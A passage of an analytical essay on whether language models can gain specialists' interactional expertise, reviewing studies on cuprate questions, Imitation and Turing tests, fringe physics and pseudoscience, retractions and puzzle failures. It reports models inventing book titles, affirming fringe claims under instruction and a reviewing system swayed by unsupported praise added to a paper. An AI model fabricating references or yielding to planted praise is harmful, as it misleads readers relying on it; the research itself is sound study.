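In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), a larger group of physicists questioned models more systematically. The 12 experts wrote 67 questions about cuprates, ceramics containing copper and oxygen. Some cuprates carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. Physicists discovered this in 1986 and, after four decades of research papers, still disagree about why it happens.

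The researchers collected answers from six systems in December 2024. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Perplexity could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built, answered from 1,726 experimental papers. Most of these papers came from the reference lists of 15 review articles that the experts had recommended. Experts then marked the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of several qualities, including whether an answer was complete, whether it cited good evidence and whether it presented the different sides of a dispute.

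The systems generally did well on questions about well-defined quantities. All six gave satisfactory answers, for example, when the experts asked at what level of doping the Lifshitz transition occurs in a particular cuprate. (Doping means changing a material's composition to alter the number of charge carriers, and the Lifshitz transition is a change in how its electrons behave.)

The systems did much worse on a question about the evidence for a quantum critical point, a hidden change of phase at absolute zero that some physicists think explains the cuprates' odd behaviour. The experts wanted ten pieces of evidence, and even the best answers included only a few. Some of the papers the systems missed were in the collection but did not contain the words "quantum critical point". A specialist knows that those experiments are relevant, but the systems mostly found papers whose wording resembled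 the question's.

The systems also repeated early evidence about how electrons pair up in one group of cuprates without mentioning later work that had revised it, although the later papers were in the collection. Collins made a similar mistake in his second Imitation Game, when he blamed the wind for noise that physicists had since traced to the ground. But Collins had missed the newer work, whereas the systems had it available and failed to connect it with the old. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that text isn't enough, and better evidence that the systems of 2024 used their sources poorly.

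The panel's most relevant complaint is that the models confused speculation with accepted consensus. Guo and colleagues presume this is because the models' training included unreviewed and fringe material from the internet. NotebookLM, which worked only from the selected papers, did better than the four web-searching systems on completeness, balance and evidence. This fits Collins's view that newcomers benefit when a group limits what they hear, though here the experts set the limit by choosing the papers.

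Guo and colleagues concluded that the systems fell "significantly short" of expert performance. They didn't have human answers marked blind alongside the systems' answers, so we don't know whether a new doctoral student, or a sociologist who had spent ten years with the field, would have done better. The experts also marked only first answers. Several reported that answers improved when they asked follow-up questions, which could mean that the marks understated the systems' abilities, or that the follow-up questions supplied part of the answer.

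The models are also nearly two years old. By the time Guo and colleagues wrote up the results, some panel members had noticed that newer versions handled text better.

A more recent project had more success with the same field. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) took the most-cited tenth of about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and had a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly each paper supported each of nine competing explanations. About 5,400 papers supported at least one explanation to some degree. The combined ratings showed which explanations physicists favoured for which materials, and how opinion shifted after each new class of superconductor appeared. Many of these patterns matched what specialists already believed.

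This suggests that a model can recover the outline of a long scientific dispute from published text. But experts had already settled the list of nine explanations and written 25 worked examples for the model. Cheng and colleagues also added up thousands of ratings, which is a different task from answering a sceptical physicist who wants to know why one side isn't convinced.

### Examinations and expert questions

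Passing examinations and talking like a specialist are different abilities, as Collins's second Imitation Game shows. The astronomers and astrophysicists who took part had passed many examinations that Collins could not have passed, yet the gravitational-wave physicists gave his answers clearly higher marks. So a few bad answers on cuprates are worth worrying about, even though language models now do very well on examinations in many professional and scientific subjects.

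Examinations often require calculation, which belongs to contributory expertise. They also mostly cover what a field has settled, because the examiner needs an answer to mark against. The question about the Lifshitz transition would suit an examination quite well, but the one about the quantum critical point would not, because a good answer has to gather evidence from many kinds of experiment and say how far each one supports a disputed idea.

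Candidates can also normally assume that an examination question makes sense. If an examiner mentions a neutron star of 10 solar masses, most students will use the figure in their calculation. Specialists who heard it from a colleague would stop to question it. Some examinations include trick questions, and examiners could write more, but a trick stops working once students can learn it from revision guides.

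An examiner writes the questions before seeing any answers, so an exam can't follow up on a vague answer the way a specialist in conversation can. Collins's exchange with Barish became interesting only at the follow-up, because Collins's opening argument and Barish's first answer both sounded complete. A model that has read many opening arguments might supply a good one from memory, and a specialist would need a second or third question to find out whether the model understood it.

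A high examination score shows that a model knows more than the vocabulary. This matters because a model without the basic physics would soon sound foolish to physicists. But the score doesn't distinguish a speaker like Collins from one like the astronomers.

### Can a model pass for a particular philosopher?

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the best-known test of whether expert judges can tell a model's answers from those of the person it imitates. The researchers took GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and trained it further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

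The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. If experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random among all five, they recognised it in a proportion *p* of cases, where

*p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ 5 = 0.51

This makes *p* about 0.39, so under this simple model, people who knew Dennett's work well recognised his answer in only about two in five cases. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, choosing correctly 48% of the time, while people without a background in philosophy scored close to chance.

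That was an impressive result for such an early model, and a current one would presumably be harder to detect. But the experts could only read short, finished answers, and couldn't ask the author to defend one or to say which objection had worried him most. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that their experiment was not a Turing test, and they assumed that experts would detect the model in a proper one.

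Dennett also published a great deal, and writing is a large part of a philosopher's work, so the model had an unusually good record to learn from. Gravitational-wave physicists' papers show much less about how they argue with colleagues.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, came closer to a real conversation. They used ten years of private messages from one of the paper's authors to build a system that imitated that author. The author's friends and colleagues acted as judges, chatting with two hidden players for up to ten minutes. In 20 rounds, the players were the author and the system, and the judges chose the author 13 times. In another ten, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the judges chose the system seven times. With so few rounds, guessing could easily have produced either result.

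Wellyanto and colleagues made the players discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. Collins and Evans also banned some personal questions in the first physics game. Such bans improve the conversation but remove the questions that give a friend the greatest advantage over a stranger.

How much the judge knows probably matters a great deal. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another recent test, in which people who knew a volunteer ranked possible replies to messages by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Models trained on the volunteer's messages failed to convince these acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Similarly, in Collins's second game, one physicist from outside the specialty gave marks that were close to random.

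### Speaking as a member of a group

The Imitation Game is normally about groups rather than individuals. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, ran a similar study without judges. They asked four models to answer questions as a member of one of 16 American social groups, such as Black women, people born between about 1997 and 2005, or people with impaired vision. They also recruited 3,200 people, some to answer as themselves and others to answer as they thought a member of a different group would.

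Wang and colleagues then used software to measure whether each model's answers were closer to the members' own words or to the outsiders' imitations. They applied six measures of similarity to four models' answers to a question about what it is like to be a member of the group, which gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people.

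The results varied by question. On political questions, the models resembled outsiders in only 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, compared with 27 for people with impaired vision. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

For example, when answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. A blind person would be unlikely to start there, though a sighted person pretending to be blind might. In Collins and Evans's games, sighted people who posed as blind were much less convincing than blind people who posed as sighted.

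Wang and colleagues think this happens because people seldom state their own race or disability when they write, so text that mentions a group is often by someone outside it. A label such as "Black woman" would then be a poor guide to how Black women write. In support of this, the models' answers often, though not always, moved closer to those of Black men and women when the prompt gave a typical name instead of the label. The models had evidently learned something about how members of these groups talk but didn't use it when prompted with the label.

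The same could happen with specialists. Journalists identify the physicists they write about as physicists, but physicists writing for one another don't announce their profession. A model told to answer as a gravitational-wave physicist might therefore write like a journalist's portrayal of one, even if it could do better when continuing a technical discussion. This study did not test that, and unlike a social group, a specialty has members who write most of the technical text about it.

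The models also gave less varied answers than people did. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only about three of the five possible positions. A specialist would notice this in a field with several competing views, although Guo's panel found that models often acknowledged more than one view of the cuprates.

Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023, and two of the four were small even then. They argue that newer models will have the same problem if developers train them the same way. This may be right, but developers now add much more training after the model has learned to predict text, and the study can't show what difference that makes.

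### Passing as human

Models now do well in Turing tests judged by ordinary people. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when researchers gave it a character to play. The judges were Americans chatting in English, probably the easiest setting for a model.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a harder test in May 2026, a full Imitation Game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 as the pretender. Models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier games, even the children of Somali immigrants, raised in Finland, had struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority. The researchers therefore predicted that the judges would catch the model.

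Thirty-six people finished the game. Each asked another participant and the model any questions they liked, then said which was the human. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which gives an identification ratio of 0.03, about what guessing would produce.

The judges' reasons for their verdicts partly explain this. Judges who relied on language, especially slang and casual grammar, were wrong more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. The model wrote convincing colloquial Finnish, which the judges took as a sign that the writer was a person. Questions about memories, tastes and feelings worked slightly better, at 0.14. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models did best, at 0.29, but there were only 24 of them and the advantage could have been due to chance.

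This result strongly supports the claim that a model can learn a society's everyday talk without growing up in it. It doesn't show that a model can acquire interactional expertise in a science, because ordinary Finns cannot judge whether someone understands the noise in a gravitational-wave detector, and Collins's astronomers would no doubt pass as human too.

A model can also fail a Turing test for reasons unrelated to its understanding of the specialty. The judge is looking for a machine, and may identify one by its answer to a trick question about word games or because it knows too much about too many subjects. When Collins posed as a physicist, the judges knew that both players were human, so they had to base their verdict mostly on the physics.

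Segersven and Arminen ran a more specialised Turing test among rock climbers in 2025, which Segersven and Henttonen summarise in one sentence. The model was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. If the strong interactional hypothesis is right, a non-climber who had spent years talking with climbers could have done so, so the model fell short of full interactional expertise in climbing. A lack of training text seems an unlikely explanation, because climbers have written a great deal about fear. The model might instead have learned in later training to avoid claiming feelings, but the summary doesn't give enough detail to tell.

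### The missing game

No Imitation Game with a language model as the pretender and scientists as the judges has come to light, with 2026 models or earlier ones. The tests that researchers have run each lack some part of it:

| Test | Who judged the answers | Could the judges choose the questions? | Did a real member answer the same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave prompts | Collins and his co-authors | Yes, but they report no follow-ups | No |
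| Superconductivity panel | Specialists in the field | Yes, but they marked only first answers | No |
| Dennett test | Experts on Dennett, blog readers and lay people | No | Yes, Dennett |
| Personal Imitation Game | The author's friends and colleagues | Within a set topic | Yes, the author, in 20 of the 30 rounds |
| Finnish Turing test | People recruited through a Finnish university | Yes, including follow-ups | Yes |

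Researchers could run the missing game at little expense by repeating Collins's second game with new questions. Collins published the old ones in 2016, so a current model has probably been trained on them. The researchers would need to edit all the answers to a similar length and style, shuffle the model's in with the people's, and ask the markers to judge only whether each author seemed to know the field. They could then compare the model's total with the people's.

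## Can language models tell which work a field takes seriously?

Collins and his co-authors consider knowing what not to read an important skill for professional scientists, and they think scientists acquire it through long face-to-face contact. If they are right, language models should be poor at telling which work a field takes seriously, and worst where specialists have not yet put their opinions in writing. Researchers have tested models on fringe physics, a discredited medical claim, retracted papers and pseudoscience. Nearly all of these tests concern matters that specialists have already settled.

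### Two assistants that trusted the fringe

For their demonstration with fringe papers, Collins and colleagues set up two altered versions of ChatGPT, both running on GPT-5.1. One dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this number very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts it.

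Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, the two physicists on the team, chose ten papers on each subject from viXra, a server for alternative views whose name is arXiv spelt backwards. The instructions told each version to treat its ten papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. The physicists also wrote the questions, five on the constant and six on gravitational waves, and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. They marked the standard GPT-5.1's answers to the same questions too. Four of the questions show the pattern, with the two physicists' marks in brackets:

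| Question | Physicists' own answer | Standard GPT-5.1 | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine structure constant? | Nobody knows yet | Not so far, but probably (6, 10) | Yes (1, 1) |
| Can it be derived from the best way of packing objects together? | No, any match is a coincidence | There is no theoretical basis for this (7, 8) | Yes (0, 0) |
| Has LIGO detected gravitational waves? | Yes | Yes, dozens of times (8, 7) | It has detected waves, but not ripples in space-time (2, 2) |
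| Are there other ways to detect them? | Yes, such as timing pulsars | Yes, such as timing pulsars (8, 10) | Yes, such as precision accelerometers and radio antennas (2, 1) |

The standard model averaged 7.8 on the constant and 7.9 on gravitational waves, and never scored below 6. The altered version averaged 1.4 on gravitational waves. The physicists disagreed most about the standard model's answer about a deeper law, which one scored 6 and the other 10. That question was the closest to current research, so perhaps they differed over how confidently a speculative answer should be worded.

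The altered version's answers read like competent literature reviews. One formula it presented uses powers of the golden ratio and matches the measured value of the constant to nine figures. Physicists dismiss the match as a coincidence, because anyone free to combine whole numbers and mathematical constants can get close to almost any value. The formula would still impress someone who judged it only by its accuracy.

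Other mistakes were easier to catch, and a careful student could have objected to them without knowing anything about the authors' reputations. The altered version called its formulas for the constant "mutually consistent", although one gave about 136.85 for a quantity that physicists have measured as 137.036. It also explained LIGO's signals as waves in the quantum vacuum, as changes in the strength of gravity and possibly as electromagnetic radiation, and treated these rival explanations as supporting one another.

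### Following instructions

The altered versions followed their instructions. An actor playing a physicist who rejects relativity could have given the same answers, and so could Grote or Sutton. The low marks therefore don't show that GPT-5.1 can't recognise fringe science. If anything, the standard model's marks suggest that it can follow the mainstream when not instructed otherwise, since both versions had the same weights.

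The demonstration shows that a model can remain fluent even when its answers no longer reflect sound judgement. Collins's non-physicist co-authors say they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without the physicists' help. But the team didn't test any other outsiders, and some might have been suspicious of the altered version's answers on gravitational waves, which contain repeated, explicit statements of disagreement with general relativity.

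The standard model's high marks are also limited evidence. Collins and colleagues point out that most of the answers are now well established, and they expect models to follow the mainstream in technical subjects because mainstream views dominate online writing about them. The standard model did not have to read an unfamiliar paper and decide whether a specialist would take it seriously. The team could have tested this by giving it the viXra papers mixed with mainstream ones, without telling it to trust either.

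*PseudoBench* (2026), a larger test from Shanghai, gives a better idea of how much instructions matter. It covers seven research agents, which are systems that plan a study, carry it out and write it up. Six used GPT-5.4 and one used Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers gave each agent 200 pseudoscientific claims, including one about a perpetual motion machine, and asked for a paper supporting each. The agents refused outright at most 4% of the time. Of the papers they wrote, between 1.5% and 13.4% rejected the claim.

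Much of what looked like gullibility was compliance with the request. When the researchers gave one of the agents, Codex, the same claims with a neutral prompt, the share of its papers that rejected the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%, and the papers' average persuasiveness score fell from 74 to 20 out of 100.

Even with the neutral prompt, Codex failed to clearly reject about half of the claims, though none deserved to be taken seriously. Some of those papers may still have cast doubt on the claim, because the researchers counted a paper as a rejection only if it got the lowest score on a five-point scale for preserving the claim.

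The agents also preserved claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully than claims about mysticism or mathematics. The researchers suggest that an agent can easily check a mathematical claim, whereas a false physics claim comes with formulas and experiments that the agent can elaborate but not immediately refute. Ginsparg's software similarly flagged cranks but missed Weber's late work. In both cases, bad science was harder to catch when it looked more like good science. But the researchers chose absurd claims, most of which a science graduate from almost any field could reject. An agent that accepts them either lacks something more basic than experience of one specialty or follows instructions too readily.

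### Disputes that ended long ago

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models (18 according to their text, 19 according to their table) whether vaccines cause autism. Every model correctly said no, and most mentioned that Wakefield's 1998 study had been discredited or retracted.

Collins and Thorne suggest that the models succeeded either because the written record now points clearly against the claim or because developers corrected the models by hand where it didn't.

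We can't determine from the panel which explanation is right. If the models learned the verdict from text, then a model can learn a field's judgement from the written record, at least once the dispute is over. If the developers supplied it, the models are only repeating the developers' judgement. Researchers could learn more by testing models before post-training, as Luo and colleagues did with neuroscience results, although developers might also have filtered the text used in the initial training.

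Collins and Thorne planned to go on asking the same question for a year or so, though their paper reports only the first round. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the American health secretary, had just promised a massive research effort to find the cause of autism within months, and they wondered whether new publications or political pressure would change the models' answers. Repeating the question would be a better test than asking it once, because specialists would discount a large number of poor papers, while the answers of a model that simply reflected the volume of text would start to change.

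*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three open models did not start treating both sides as equally credible when users doubted science on which there is a consensus. But one of the models hardly responded to the scepticism at all, and an analysis of its internal activity found no simple, linear representation of the user's doubt. An interactional expert would notice the doubt and have an answer to it, so steadiness alone is weak evidence of good judgement.

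### Papers that journals have withdrawn

When a journal retracts a paper, it states in writing that readers should no longer rely on it. A model should therefore be able to learn about retractions without contact with specialists. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this with three open models that could not search the web. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of social media attention, and asked whether each had been retracted. The best model recognised 18% of them and the worst 12%. When the models recognised a retraction and explained it in detail, they usually got the reasons wrong.

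The correct answers were not just lucky guesses. All three models recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such agreement. Thelwall also gave the models the titles and abstracts of about 34,000 ordinary articles, and they wrongly called an article retracted in only about 0.06% of their usable answers.

Retractions are so rare, though, that even this would cause problems. Suppose 20 papers in a collection of 10,000 have been retracted. A model that recognises 15% of retracted papers would find three of them, but with a false alarm rate of 0.06% it would also flag about six unretracted papers, so about two thirds of the papers it flagged would be false alarms.

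The models performed poorly, but this does not support Collins's case for immersion. They had probably trained on text about many of these retractions, and Thelwall suggests that they may store the information in a way that a title and abstract seldom retrieve. He did not give specialists the same test, and a model with web access could look up the answer. The three models were also well behind today's leading systems.

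Recognising a retraction is also different from taking it into account. Thelwall writes that an earlier study he did with colleagues, *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), suggests that models might never consider whether an article has been retracted when they answer a question about its subject. They might lack the information, or they might have it but fail to connect it with the question. His later results suggest that, for models without web access, missing information is the main reason.

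Thelwall also asked his three models whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors of method. Depending on the model and the journal, they reported such errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the articles for which they gave a usable answer. When he checked 30 of the articles himself, he found plausible errors in only two. A model that reports errors in almost every article can't use them to decide which work to ignore. Specialists often don't need to find errors to decide this, as their response to Clapham's paper showed.

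The way authors describe their own work can also mislead a model. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports that a reviewing system gave a paper higher marks after researchers added exaggerated, unsupported praise to its key sections. Clapham's professional style did not mislead the gravitational wave specialists in this way.

Developers can prompt a model to consider more than a paper's text. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) includes a prompt for deciding whether a biomedical paper should be retracted, with instructions to consider the reputations of the journal and the authors. Several of the physicists' eight grounds for ignoring Clapham's paper were similar, so a reader can learn some of them without joining a research group. But the model also needs information about those reputations, which the prompt doesn't provide and specialists may discuss mostly in private.

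### How much to believe a result

Specialists also have to decide how much to conclude from the papers they take seriously. For example, a trial might find that a drug reduced pain in 60% of its patients. Someone who reports that "the drug reduces pain" leaves out the percentage and the fact that the result comes only from the patients in that trial.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of texts from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For full medical articles, the odds of a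 broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by experts for other doctors.

A lack of immersion probably doesn't fully explain these results. Doctors who discuss trials with colleagues learn not to read too much into a single trial. None of the ten models had that experience, yet they behaved very differently. Summaries by the three Claude models were not significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain broad conclusions. Reducing the randomness with which a model chooses its words made broad conclusions much less common, though it couldn't have taught the model anything about medicine. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common. These differences suggest that how developers train and configure a model strongly affects how often it draws broad conclusions.

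Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source, but did not ask whether specialists would have accepted the summary's broader conclusion. Sometimes specialists would have, because later trials had supported it. The study shows that many models from 2025 and earlier left out the caution in their sources, but it does not show how well any of them understood when caution was necessary.

### Disputes that are still open

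Collins and people who think the written record can replace immersion both expect models to get settled science right. They disagree about how models handle live disputes, so we can't use the vaccine panel or the marks of the standard GPT-5.1 to choose between their views.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether models can tell which new papers specialists take seriously in an ongoing dispute. *PseudoBench* excludes frontier hypotheses and real controversies so that agents do not get credit for suppressing unusual but legitimate ideas. Thelwall used papers that journals had already ruled on, and Collins and colleagues asked mostly about established physics.

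Cheng and colleagues came closer with their map of opinion on superconductivity. But they used only highly cited papers, so citations had already filtered out most of what to ignore, with the benefit of hindsight. They checked the ratings on 50 randomly chosen papers and found that rewording the prompt changed them little, while switching to a different model changed them more. Stable ratings can still be wrong, and there is no definitive answer to check them against while the dispute continues.

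The superconductivity panel's complaint that models confused speculation with consensus is the most direct hint that they may have trouble telling which work a field takes seriously. But the panel was judging the models' answers to questions, not their ability to pick out the papers worth reading.

A proper test would use papers that came out after the model's training ended and had not yet been cited. Specialists would say privately which papers they intended to read and whose results they believed, and the model would try to predict their answers. Scientists from neighbouring fields would do the same, to show how well someone can predict with a general scientific education. The test would have to include some papers like Weber's late work, because papers by obvious cranks alone would make the task too easy. Specialists in a live dispute will disagree about some of the papers, so the researchers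 would need to know how often two specialists agree before concluding that a model had failed.

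## Which mistakes point to missing immersion, and which have other causes?

Collins blames many of language models' mistakes on a lack of socialization, but the same mistake can have several causes. A model might reason badly, misread what the questioner wants, or guess because its training rewarded guessing. Some of the best-known mistakes also involve questions about goats, cats and boxes, which people can answer without belonging to any specialty.

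### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026, Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Robert Evans published a classification of 13 kinds of failure, which they blame mainly on the models' sources of information. Three are failures of reflexivity, four come from the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

Reflexivity here means considering how much you know before you make a claim. Collins and Thorne say that people do this and models don't. An invented reference is a natural example, because the model lacks the information and answers anyway. The researchers call this tendency a "response imperative", according to Cardiff Metropolitan University. Accepting a user's false premise would fit the group about interaction. This happened when Collins and colleagues asked a model for a paper about an impossibly heavy neutron star. A slip in arithmetic would be a technical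 mistake.

Classifying a mistake doesn't explain it, though. In the neutron star case, the model may have gone along with the user, failed to check what it knew, or skipped a calculation. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many of the same failures as problems of reasoning rather than of sources, and report that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple scenarios. To find out which explanation is right for a given mistake, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the mistake goes away.

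| Suspected cause | A change that should remove the mistake |
|---|---|
| No immersion in the specialty | Long contact with its members, after more reading and more time to think have failed to help |
| Weak reasoning | More time to work through the problem before answering |
| A famous answer crowding out the right one | New wording, so that the problem no longer resembles the famous one |
| Reading the prompt as a textbook exercise | A statement that the situation is real, or a request to point out anything odd |
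| Training that rewards guessing | A marking scheme in which a wrong answer costs more than "I don't know" |

None of these is a perfect test. Asking a model to point out anything odd, for example, also tells it that there is something odd to find.

### The books that Collins didn't write

Collins once asked ChatGPT who he was, and the answer listed six books he had supposedly written. Two were correct. Of the other four, one had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one didn't exist as far as he could see, and two were altered versions of other writers' titles. Nothing in the style of the answer would have made a reader who didn't know his work suspicious of those four.

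A referee for Collins's 2024 article objected that the example was out of date, because a later version of ChatGPT had not invented any books. Collins replied that the referee might have asked a different question or been lucky. He also pointed out that developers could fix this mistake by adding software to check titles against a list of books, but the model would still invent things wherever no such list existed. If the developers had found a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked.

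That's a reasonable request, but the referee could have made a similar one. Collins attributes the invented books to the model having no family to teach it the difference between true and false, but he didn't test this explanation against simpler ones.

One simpler explanation is that guessing pays. Suppose that a model has a one-in-five chance of naming a sixth book correctly. If its training gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess earns 0.2 points on average and an honest admission earns none. The model will learn to guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the guess is worth

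(0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 1) = −0.6

and the admission becomes the better choice. In general, if a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). Students guess in multiple-choice examinations for the same reason, and they all had a primary socialization.

Poor sources may have contributed too. Collins thinks he has about 250 publications, but Google Scholar credited him with 503 items, and he didn't recognise most of the extra ones. Someone who relied on the public record could get his list wrong without making anything up.

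Immersion in the sociology of science would probably not prevent this mistake. After ten years among Collins's colleagues, a person would know his most famous books and might well be vague about the rest, but would look those up or admit to not remembering them. A model with web access can also look them up, without gaining any social contact. Collins could fairly answer that looking things up hides the tendency to guess without curing it. But if the tendency remains, it suggests a problem with the model's general training or with how developers reward it, and is only weak evidence about whether the model needed contact with specialists.

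### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins's most striking demonstration uses the Monty Hall puzzle, named after a game show host. One of three boxes contains a car, and the other two each contain a goat. The contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens one of the other boxes, say C, to show a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to B.

Many people think that switching makes no difference, but it doubles the chance of winning the car. At the start, each box has a one-in-three chance of containing it. If the car is in A, the host can open either of the other boxes, so he opens C half the time. If it's in B, he has to open C. If it's in C, he can't. His overall chance of opening C is therefore

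(1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/2

and the chance that the car is in A, given that he opened C, is

(1/3 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 1/3

Box A is still a one-in-three bet, so the car is in B two times in three.

In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version of the puzzle in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A contestant chooses A, the host shows a goat in C, and the question is whether the contestant should change. All 20 models advised switching to B. Seven of the answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only in passing. Claude, for example, wrote that even with limited resources "the math remains the same".

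The researchers also asked people the same question, after explaining the original puzzle and its solution. All ten people whose replies they kept suggested that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car. Several mentioned milk or meat, and one pointed out that there would be no petrol.

A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which contains one two times in three, while B contains one only one time in three. If a goat is worth *g* to the contestant and a car is worth *c*, the average value of each choice is

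staying: (2/3)*g* + (1/3)*c*

switching: (1/3)*g* + (2/3)*c*

so staying is better exactly when the goat is worth more than the car. One person found an even better answer, which was to switch to C. The host has already shown that C contains a goat, so if the rules allow this choice, it can't fail.

The models got the probabilities right, while two of the ten people wrongly thought that the remaining boxes had equal odds. But the people noticed that the answer depends on what the contestant wants, and no model did.

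### How much does the goat experiment show?

The small number of people is not the main problem. Collins and Thorne received replies from 14 people and excluded four: two who gave no explanation and two who got caught up in disputing the solution to the original puzzle. Even if we count all four as having missed the point about goats, ten of the 14 people mentioned the goat's value and none of the 20 models did. If people and models had been equally likely to mention it, and all 34 answers had been independent, the chance of all ten mentions coming from people would have been about one in 130,000. The models' answers were not really independent, since 14 of the 20 systems came from four developers, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

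It's harder to say what caused the difference. The researchers had just explained the solution to a puzzle to the people when they asked them almost the same question again, with an apocalypse added. The people may well have thought that nobody would ask it again unless the apocalypse mattered. The models saw only the new version, so they didn't have this clue. But the explanation could also have made the task harder for the people by fixing the standard answer in their minds. Collins and Thorne could have checked by giving some models the same explanation and leaving it out for some of the people.

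The prompt is also ambiguous. The survivors "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", and in that game the car is the prize. Puzzle-setters often add a setting that has no effect on the answer, so a model that treats the apocalypse as irrelevant is following a normal convention. One human respondent answered both ways, adding that the original logic applied if the survivors still wanted the car, which was probably the best kind of reply. The models failed to consider what the contestant wanted, though their answers were not strictly wrong.

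A lack of immersion in the relevant group is unlikely to explain this fault, because none of the ten respondents had lived through an apocalypse either. They knew about goats and petrol from general knowledge and presumably from novels and films, and the models' training text is full of both. A researcher could check that the models have this knowledge by asking them whether a survivor would rather have a goat or petrol. Collins and Thorne don't report doing so, but most models would probably recognise the advantages of a goat.

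*BrainBench* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in a more ordinary setting. Walking to a nearby place usually makes sense, but not to a car wash when the car needs washing. Models averaged only 40% on questions with a hidden physical requirement like this one. *BrainBench* attributes the failure to habits learned from similar-sounding situations, because the models have the necessary knowledge about cars but don't apply it.

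Collins could still argue that a childhood among other people teaches someone when to apply such knowledge. One of his respondents ended an answer with "It's about context, innit?" But that argument would be about primary socialization, which every adult has had, so it wouldn't help show that a well-read learner needs ten years of conferences to talk about gravitational waves.

### The dead cat

In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a closed box with a radioactive substance that may or may not trigger its death. The writer Nikhil Anand gave GPT-4o a version in which the cat was already dead when it went into the box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely it was to be alive when somebody opened the box a day later. GPT-4o's answer was "50%".

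Anand also tried the old puzzle about a farmer who has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a small boat. He removed the wolf and the cabbage, so the farmer only had to row across with the goat. The model gave a complicated solution with return trips.

In this kind of mistake, called overshadowing, a model gives the standard answer to a familiar problem when a changed detail makes that answer wrong. Collins and Thorne think it happens when the written record repeats the standard answer so often that the model keeps giving it despite the changed detail. They contrast this with the failure on new questions, where too little has been written. But they add in passing that the post-apocalypse puzzle could be an example of overshadowing too.

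The models may have failed because nobody had written about goats in a post-apocalyptic Monty Hall game, or because thousands of pages about the original puzzle say "switch". The second explanation, overshadowing, predicts more errors when the original puzzle is more familiar, whereas a simple lack of text about the new version should cause the same trouble however famous the original is.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is three days after Friday.

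Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered three originals and three altered versions. The results went in opposite directions:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

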